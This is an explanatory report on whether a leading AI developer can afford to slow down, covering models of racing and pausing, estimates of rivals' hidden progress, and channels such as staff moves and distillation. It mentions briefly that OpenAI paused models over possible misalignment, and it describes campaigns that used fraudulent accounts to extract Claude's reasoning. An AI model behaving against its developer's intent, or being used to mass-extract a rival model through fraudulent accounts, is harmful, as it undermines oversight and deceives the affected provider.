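# Uncertainty about rivals' progress and whether a frontier AI leader dares to slow down

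## What a leader must know before it slows down

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Chinese competitors such as ByteDance and DeepSeek. They compete for customers, investment and researchers, and each tries to train a more capable model than the others. Several of the people who run these companies also say that the technology may be advancing faster than society can adapt. In a 2025 conversation in Paris, transcribed in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that authoritarian countries could win if his company builds too slowly, and that the dangers of the technology itself could prevail if it builds too fast.

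A leading developer can always slow down on its own, but whether it keeps its lead if it does depends on how far ahead it is. It can't be sure of that, because companies keep their newest models private for a while and it has to guess how good its rivals' best models are.

### Leaders, leads and slowdowns

The leader is the developer with the most capable model, released or not, and a follower is any developer behind it. The lead changes hands quickly. In January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that his company had seemed to lag OpenAI a year earlier. He replied that he had always expected to return to the top of the leaderboards. By August, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler thought Google had fallen behind again (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*,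 2026).

Leaderboards rank deployed models, which customers can use, such as Google's Gemini 3. An internal model is one that a developer has built, and may be using for its own work, but has not released. Meta had internal models in January 2026, according to its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported him saying that the company's new laboratory had delivered its first models internally and that they were "looking really good", but outsiders had only his word for this.

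The lead is the time a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present internal capability. People in the industry often describe leads as lengths of time. Hassabis said Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind" the frontier, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview. If he was comparing released models, the American leader's unreleased progress makes the true lead longer, and the Chinese companies' unreleased progress makes it shorter.

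A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which a developer's capabilities grow. A company that moves half of the computing power meant for its next model to testing the current one has slowed down. Stopping all work that would make its models more capable would be a pause. Real cases tend to fall between these two. Siegler reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing development on some of its models while it worked through possible misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended. A company that halts some models can still improve others. A release delay is different because the developer holds a finished model back from the public but carries on developing. Siegler counted both Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that had held models back in 2026, and such a model can still help its maker build the next one.

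Pacing means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can keep up with. OpenAI used the word for its own measures that August, and Amodei adopted it in a September essay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), has since defined it formally in a model of two firms that each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. A firm is pacing if it has reached the threshold and then moves at speed *g*. If *g* is one half, a pacing firm develops at half speed and, in the model, runs no risk of disaster.

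A firm already above the threshold has to wait for safety to catch up. If its capability is a distance *D* ahead of safety, and safety advances at rate *g*, the pause must last *D*/*g*. The danger persists during the pause because the too-capable model still exists. If the firm is three months of full-speed work above the threshold and safety advances at half speed, the pause must last six months.

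### How much time a lead buys

Whether the leader can afford those six months is a matter of arithmetic. Take as the unit a month of progress, the amount by which the leader improves in one month at full speed. Let *G* be the capability gap in these units and *f* the follower's speed as a multiple of the leader's full speed. The lead is then

*L* = *G* / *f*.

A leader that pauses for a time *S* loses first place only if *S* is longer than its lead, *L*. If the follower is six months of progress behind and works as fast as the leader, *L* is six months. A four-month pause would then shrink the lead to two months, while an eight-month pause would put the leader two months behind.

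A partial slowdown uses up the lead more gradually. If the leader slows to speed *v*, a follower moving at speed *f* gains *f* − *v* each month and closes a lead of *G* in *G*/(*f* − *v*) months. The follower never catches up if *f* is no greater than *v*. If the two developers were equally fast before the slowdown, a leader at half speed loses half a month of its lead each month, so a six-month lead lasts a year.

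The same gap of six months of progress looks very different once the follower's speed changes:

| Follower's speed | Lead, and time to draw level if the leader pauses | Time to draw level if the leader runs at half speed | Time to draw level if the leader never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's full speed | 12 months | Never | Never |
| Equal to it | 6 months | 12 months | Never |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

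The bottom row is an exception to the rule that a leader loses first place by slowing down only if it gives up more time than its lead. A follower that is faster even when the leader goes at full speed will pass it anyway. Slowing down makes this happen sooner, after three months instead of six in the case of a pause, and the leader's real choice is how to use the months in which it is still ahead.

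All AI developers can also slow down at once. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory had held back the growth of AI, and that Hassabis said the slower pace "may be a good thing". A shortage that halves the speed of both the leader and the follower leaves the capability gap unchanged and doubles the lead in months. No company has to give up its position, which helps explain why a company head might welcome an outside delay that he would not impose on his own company.

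All this assumes that capability is a single number and that speeds are constant, and neither is quite true. A developer that loses first place can also regain it, as Google's ups and downs show. Regaining it would be harder if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because the developer in front would then also be the fastest. Amodei expected this feedback loop to speed up model development, but in January 2026 Hassabis said it was still unknown whether the loop would fully close.

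In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the more capable of the two firms. If the leader pauses, safety can catch up until a follower that is still racing overtakes the leader. The frontier then advances again, and the risk rises with it. A pause by the follower alone doesn't affect the risk.

### Three unknowns

The leader knows its own capability and can choose its own speed, but it does not know *G* because it cannot see its rivals' internal models. Suppose its newest internal model appears to be six months of progress ahead of a rival's newest release. If the rival has made three further months of unreleased progress, the gap is really three months, and the leader would lose its place during a four-month pause that had looked safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes joint restraint harder to sustain. The longer a firm's new capabilities stay hidden,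 the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it stands to gain from secretly abandoning restraint.

The leader also does not know *f*. A rival's speed depends on how many chips it has, how good its researchers are and how much of their work AI systems already do, and companies do not publish all of this. Past speed is an uncertain guide, because a rival that catches up quickly by following others' work may or may not slow down when it reaches the frontier. Hassabis granted that Chinese developers were catching up fast but said, in Stellar Moments' account, that they had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier. He also thought that DeepSeek had exaggerated some of its claims about how little computing power it needed, since it had relied in part on the outputs of Western models. Insiders disagree even about the pace of the field as a whole. At Davos,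 Amodei thought AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, while Hassabis was working on a timeline of five to ten.

The leader also needs to know what rivals will do if it slows down. They might slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up because first place has come within reach. Even complete intelligence about a rival's data centres would not settle this, because the rival may not have decided yet, and its decision will depend in part on what it believes about the leader.

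How much a leader needs to know about its rival's intentions depends on the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which two firms develop at full speed until each stops for good, and every further step risks a disaster that ends the profits of both. A firm compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its profits with the chance that this development causes the disaster. To use made-up figures, if a month of work adds 4 per cent to profits at a 1 per cent risk, the firm carries on whatever its rival does, so knowing the rival's intentions is no use to it. If the month adds 1 per cent at a 4 per cent risk, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, so knowing the rival's intentions would settle its decision.

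Even a rival willing to stop if the leader does must first notice that the leader has stopped. The authors call this delay the detection lag and show that when it is long enough, both firms may keep racing indefinitely, because neither can count on the other to follow in time if it stops.

### The exchange at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis, who both face this decision, discussed it publicly on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Their session was called "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have). Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that it would take some coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own and wished they had five to ten years.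 He then asked why the industry could not slow down to that timeline.

Minton Beddoes, the chair, suggested that he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

*Racing to Ruin* opens with Davos but combines remarks from two conversations. Hassabis's best-known line, "I think so", comes from a separate interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes from a newsletter by Robert Wright. Chang had asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. The paper and Transformer also both attribute to Amodei a remark about a slower pace: "I would prefer that. I think that would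 be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's own machine-made transcript attributes the remark to Hassabis, as do Gee's transcript and the one in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). The correction changes little about Amodei's position, since he is on record in his own words as wanting more time. But it does mean that he expressed his doubt about enforcement before Hassabis's remark, not in reply to it.

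Transformer called the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Fudenberg and Koh think that when the danger is high, the problem is coordination, and a firm that is sure its rival has stopped wants to stop too. What Hassabis said fits both games, because in each the players prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in what a developer would do after everyone else had stopped, which Chang did not ask about. Reliable information about rivals could be enough to end the race if the problem is coordination, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would also have to enforce the pause.

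### Companies and states

Amodei's "they" referred to foreign adversaries, chiefly China, and he distinguished them sharply from his commercial rivals. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two could work it out. But he is one participant speaking about one rival, and several other American companies would also have to agree. The pauses and essays of autumn 2026 have since been a first test of his confidence.

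Each unknown looks different in the two races. Companies need revenue. Amodei put Anthropic's at $100 million in 2023 and $10 billion in 2025, and attributed the growth to better models. A company that depends on selling its models has a strong reason to release them soon, and its rivals can then measure them. A government programme could keep its best system secret for years. For now, the Chinese side also consists largely of companies, so an American leader has to estimate both what ByteDance or DeepSeek can do and what their government might have them do.

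A state can also change its rival's speed, which a company mostly cannot. Chip controls lower *f*. If a shortage of chips cut a Chinese follower from the leader's speed to half of it, a lead of six months would become twelve. Amodei defends the controls on this ground, and he called withholding chips one of the biggest things the United States could do to gain time. The American administration took the opposite view, which Minton Beddoes summarised as wanting to bind China into American supply chains.

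If the rivals are two American companies, the US government could hold both to the same limit. No authority has that power over the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to the two countries, but the players in it weigh disaster against profit. A government that sees second place as a threat to its survival would value each further step more, and would accept a greater risk of disaster before it preferred to stop.

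## Estimating rivals' unreleased models from public signals

A leader can test only the models its rival has released. To estimate the unreleased ones, it works out how many months the released models trail its own, then adjusts for what both companies are keeping back. Measuring released models is now fairly routine, but the adjustment is mostly guesswork, and between companies of similar strength it can be larger than the gap itself.

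### Putting released models on one scale

Evaluators test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming. A model can be strong on one benchmark and weak on another, so evaluators combine many results into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

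The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, borrows item response theory from the design of exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates each model's capability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI (2026) used this method to score DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

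On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months before it, but on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 in three mathematics contests, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can practise on public tests but not on private ones, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

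CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which counts in its favour, but it is part of a government that is competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and points out that an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap, while CAISI's shows a widening one.

### From scores to months

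Epoch measures the gap between public Chinese and American models by taking the best Chinese model available each day and finding the last time the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases something better, and then it drops. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will therefore look small.

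Small differences in score can also greatly change the estimated gap between models. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3, which matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released four months earlier, but was 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, released in April. Epoch's uncertainty range for the Qwen score is 142 to 148. A score of 142 would have put the model level with OpenAI's o1, then seven months old, while 148 would have put it ahead of xAI's Grok 4, then two weeks old.

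The estimated gap depends just as much on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed, so this is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. To allow for chance, Epoch redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the draws. Under this rule, the average gap from January to May 2026 was four months. It was six months when Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher.

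A third method converts the difference in scores into time. The average difference was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lead about seven months. The same data can thus yield a lead of four, six or seven months. A five-month pause would look safe under the two longer estimates and unsafe under the shortest. The four-month estimate comes from a rule that resolves doubt in the follower's favor. A leader that is afraid of being overtaken might reasonably prefer that estimate, as long as it remembers that the figure already includes some caution.

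The rate also changes. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. If the field speeds up again, an 8-point gap will correspond to fewer months, even though the follower is no closer in capability.

A public gap also measures how long ago the leader's products were at the follower's current level. This is a fair guide to the lead only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

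### Why published estimates disagree

The gap between rivals can vary by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks at hacking because defenders need to know how soon dangerous skills will be available in open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer exercises that involve breaking into a simulated company network step by step, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier.

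The gap of four to seven months that AISI found is narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for models from most of 2025. AISI warned against projecting the trend forward, because in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and open models might not repeat them. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. For capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

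The Chinese company Moonshot split opinion on the size of America's AI lead when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Before the announcement, American officials and company heads had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat the strongest American models on sale, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the gap at a couple of weeks in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* (2026). Moonshot reported that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, disputes that these figures show parity.

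A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On a set of 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. But K3 did finish the network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a leader that checked only whether a rival's model could ever finish the attack would have seen no gap.

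Some headline figures measure gaps in test scores, not time. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. That 3 per cent difference might represent a few weeks of work or many months, depending on how fast scores on that test have been rising.

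Changes in how an index is calculated can also look like changes in the race. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). American companies had released better models since then, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse, so the difference between the two gaps is a poor measure of how much ground China had lost.

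| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, partly on private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
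| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Open models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch, autumn 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware also says the gap could be nine months because the United States has tightened its chip controls and American companies have made distillation harder. That is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a gap that large with the newest models. Most measured gaps are between four and eight months, which is fairly good agreement given how much the tests and rules differ, but they all describe released models.

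### What developers keep back

A model's holding time is the time between when a company finishes the model and when it releases it to the public. Outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model, but they can sometimes work out a minimum holding time. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so it held the model for at least 117 days.

Anthropic's Mythos-class models suggest a similar figure. In a forum thread from spring 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant judged from public releases that Chinese companies were less than two months behind. Another put the true gap at about six months, replying that Anthropic had Mythos internally in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released its latest model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. AISI's results show that a preview version was performing exceptionally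 well by April. Fable 5 reached the public in June, so the public waited about four months for a model of that class. This estimate is rough because the February date comes from a forum comment and Fable 5 may have benefited from later training.

Epoch dates models by their release, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that this understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. The newsletter's author adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate of the lead, as a personal estimate. It is plausible that the lead is longer than Epoch's estimate, but how much longer is hard to check. Chinese companies may also be starting to wait longer before releasing models. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use it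 for hacking.

Knowing how long a rival holds its models before release isn't enough to tell how far its best model is ahead of its released one today. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and releases each one two months after finishing it. For the first two months after a release, its best finished model is the one it has just released. For the next two, it also has an unreleased model that is four months of progress ahead. The gap averages two months, so a leader that assumes the average is always wrong by two months.

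Fudenberg and Koh cite the evaluation organisation METR on the difference between deployed and internal capabilities. In their model, they simplify this difference to a fixed delay before new capabilities become visible, and they assume that the capabilities generate profit and risk only after that delay. A real developer can immediately use an internal model to help build the next one, so a hidden model may increase the developer's speed as well as improve its current position.

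Between American companies, this hidden part can be almost all of the lead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were leading models released between February and April 2026, and all four scored between 155.1 and 156.6 in Epoch's data. At 14 points a year, that spread equals about six weeks of progress, and the uncertainty in each score is far larger than the spread. Determining which company was ahead that spring therefore required knowing what each had not released.

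### Clues to a hidden model

Developers sometimes publish results from models that outsiders can't use. For example, Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. These results are the most direct public evidence of hidden progress because they prove that a capability existed by a certain date. But the developer chooses which results to publish, and it may have used far more computing power to get them than a customer could afford. A mathematical result is also weak evidence of whether the same system can write software or run experiments.

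Computing power indicates what a developer could build. ChinaTalk recounts an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured gap is roughly half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. A leader that looked only at chips would therefore have thought itself much safer than it was.

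For a single model, computing power is an even weaker guide. Epoch's figures imply that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher. Epoch labels both figures speculative and lists the training compute of many closed American models as unknown.

Data centres are large and hard to hide, but an analyst cannot tell from the building whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training is also shifting from pre-training, in which a model learns from a mass of text, to post-training, which refines it afterwards. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian, 2026) cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training grows from about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in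 late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67 per cent to 7. An analyst who waits for signs of one enormous pre-training run could therefore miss most of the work. Counting the chips in a rival's own country can also mislead, because Chinese companies have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

Electricity is an even poorer signal. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian argues that Chinese developers are limited by advanced chips and memory rather than electricity. Spending plans run ahead of capability, whereas release dates lag behind it. A company that announces a large investment may wait years for the buildings and chips, and much of the money may go on serving customers.

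Hiring reveals which skills a company thinks it lacks, but headcount predicts little about its models. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. A few months later, DeepSeek released what CAISI then considered the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although prominent researchers who return to China attract attention. Leaks and people who change employers can reveal more than any such count, but a leader cannot rely on getting information from either.

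Developers also publish information about their own work. A system card, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a new model, may mention when testing began, which helps outsiders estimate how long the developer will hold its next model before release. However, the card describes a model that was finished some time ago. Research papers show which methods a company has tried and is willing to disclose. A company that stops publishing may have found something valuable, or it may have no new results.

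A missed release is just as hard to interpret. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, and Tom's Hardware later relayed a Reuters report that the company had postponed further releases because it lacked chips. A rival that saw only a missing release could not have told whether the company was being cautious, was short of chips, or was keeping a strong model for itself.

### An illustration: a nine-month lead

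The following numbers are invented, though they are close to the published ones. The public gap is 7 months. The leader's internal model is 4 months ahead of its own latest release, and the leader believes that the follower's is 2 months ahead of the follower's latest release. The lead is then

7 + 4 − 2 = 9 months.

The leader knows the second of these numbers, but it has to estimate the other two as well as the follower's recent speed. Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviations (their typical sizes) of 2 months for the public gap, 2 for the follower's holding time and 1 for its speed. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares:

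√(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 months.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the true lead has about a two-in-three chance of being between 6 and 12 months. A leader that paused for nine months would have an even chance of losing first place. It could pause for only about four months if it wanted to be 95 per cent sure of staying ahead.

Better information would lengthen that pause even if the race itself stayed the same. If an evaluator embedded at the follower removed all doubt about the follower's internal model by confirming that it was two months ahead, the combined standard deviation would fall to 2.2 months and the safe pause would grow to a little over five months.

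Assuming that the two errors are independent is optimistic, however, because a supply of chips that the leader had failed to notice would both speed up the follower and put its unreleased models further ahead of its public ones. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would rise to 3.6 months and the safe pause would shrink to three months.

For two American companies with no public gap, the same allowances give a lead of 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 months. With a standard deviation of 3 months, there would be a one-in-four chance that the company that thinks it leads is already behind.

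## What rivals learn through staff, suppliers, product access and espionage

Developers also learn about one another in private. They hire each other's researchers, rent computers and buy training data from the same suppliers, and try out each other's products. Governments gather intelligence on foreign companies too. A leader mostly learns from these sources how a rival builds and trains its models, and learns little about how strong the rival's internal models are.

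Courts, companies and governments have documented only some of these channels, so the ages and reliability below are rough judgements.

| Channel | What it mainly reveals | Age on arrival | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who change employer | Methods, plus capability and plans on the day they left | Weeks to months | High for their own work, lower for other teams' |
| Querying a rival's product | Capability of released models, and material for copying it | At least the holding time | High for released models |
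| Sellers of data and training environments | Methods, and the skills a rival has been training | Months | Good but partial |
| Cloud providers and investors | Plans, spending and computing power | Weeks to months | Good on amounts, poor on their purpose |
| Shared outside testers | Capability, sometimes before release | Weeks | High, but testers usually owe confidentiality |
| Press leaks | Plans and setbacks | Days | Varies with the source's motives |
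| Theft by insiders or hackers | Methods, and capability only if the thief takes a model | Months | High if the documents are genuine |
| State intelligence | Methods, chips and suppliers | Months or years, when published | Hard for outsiders to check |

### Researchers who change employer

A researcher who joins a rival knows which approaches worked at the old company and which failed, and that can save the new employer months of experiments. The researcher may also know how good the old employer's internal model was, though this knowledge becomes outdated as the old employer makes progress. If it is four months old and the new employer can judge the rival's speed since then to within 25 per cent, the estimate of the rival's present capability would be off by a month at most. In the example of the nine-month lead, the uncertainty about the follower's hidden model was two months, so a recent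 and truthful account from inside a rival would be valuable. But many employees see only part of a model's results, and confidentiality agreements usually forbid them to share those.

In September 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Lin found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced them to steal secrets, or that they used any once they worked there, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

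xAI's second attempt failed on 15 June. Lin ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Nor had xAI shown that OpenAI induced one senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to divulge information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file it again.

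These rulings concern what xAI was able to allege against OpenAI and don't settle whether any secrets left xAI. In February, the FBI was trying to prove that Li had stolen trade secrets and intended to use them to benefit OpenAI, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The firm's Sarah Tishler suggested that if the FBI succeeded, the question in the civil case would become what OpenAI knew and when.

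Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. ChinaTalk mentions blog posts about promising techniques and conversations at San Francisco house parties. News spreads quickly at a party, but it is more likely to reveal that a technique works than how a whole model performs.

### Querying a rival's product

Besides testing a rival's released model, a developer can send it a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but the leading American developers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

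In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
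|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
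| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The September totals cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but it averages about 250,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 860,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic's count for Alibaba grew quickly. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic told two senators that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Alibaba would have needed more than 2 million a day after 5 June to reach 151 million by the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, but some of the increase may be earlier traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only later.

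Many of the exchanges were attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's replies as those of its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

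Copying of this kind can be very fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic had the model before the public did, and all the campaigns disclosed in September targeted models that anyone could buy. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Rivals could therefore learn a great deal from these campaigns about how Claude solves problems, but almost nothing about Anthropic's strongest systems.

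Anthropic, meanwhile, learned about the followers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Alibaba used Claude to help develop training tasks and study model design, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A request that DeepSeek forwarded from an employee of another Chinese technology company contained the specifications and strategic aims of that company's main AI programme. Z.ai had Claude judge model outputs. If some of those models were unreleased, the traffic contained direct, though scattered, evidence of a rival's internal capability.

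### What the accused companies say

NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September disclosure, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside normal business hours. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times when the newspaper reported the June accusation, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

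China's Commerce Ministry called similar accusations by the US government groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common practice, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also reports the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

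Anthropic sells a competing product, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its accusations. But it has described them in some detail, saying in February that request data had led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. A reply that distillation is normal does not address the fraudulent accounts. The campaigns were probably large, but their effect on any particular model is much less certain.

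### Suppliers, investors, testers and leaks

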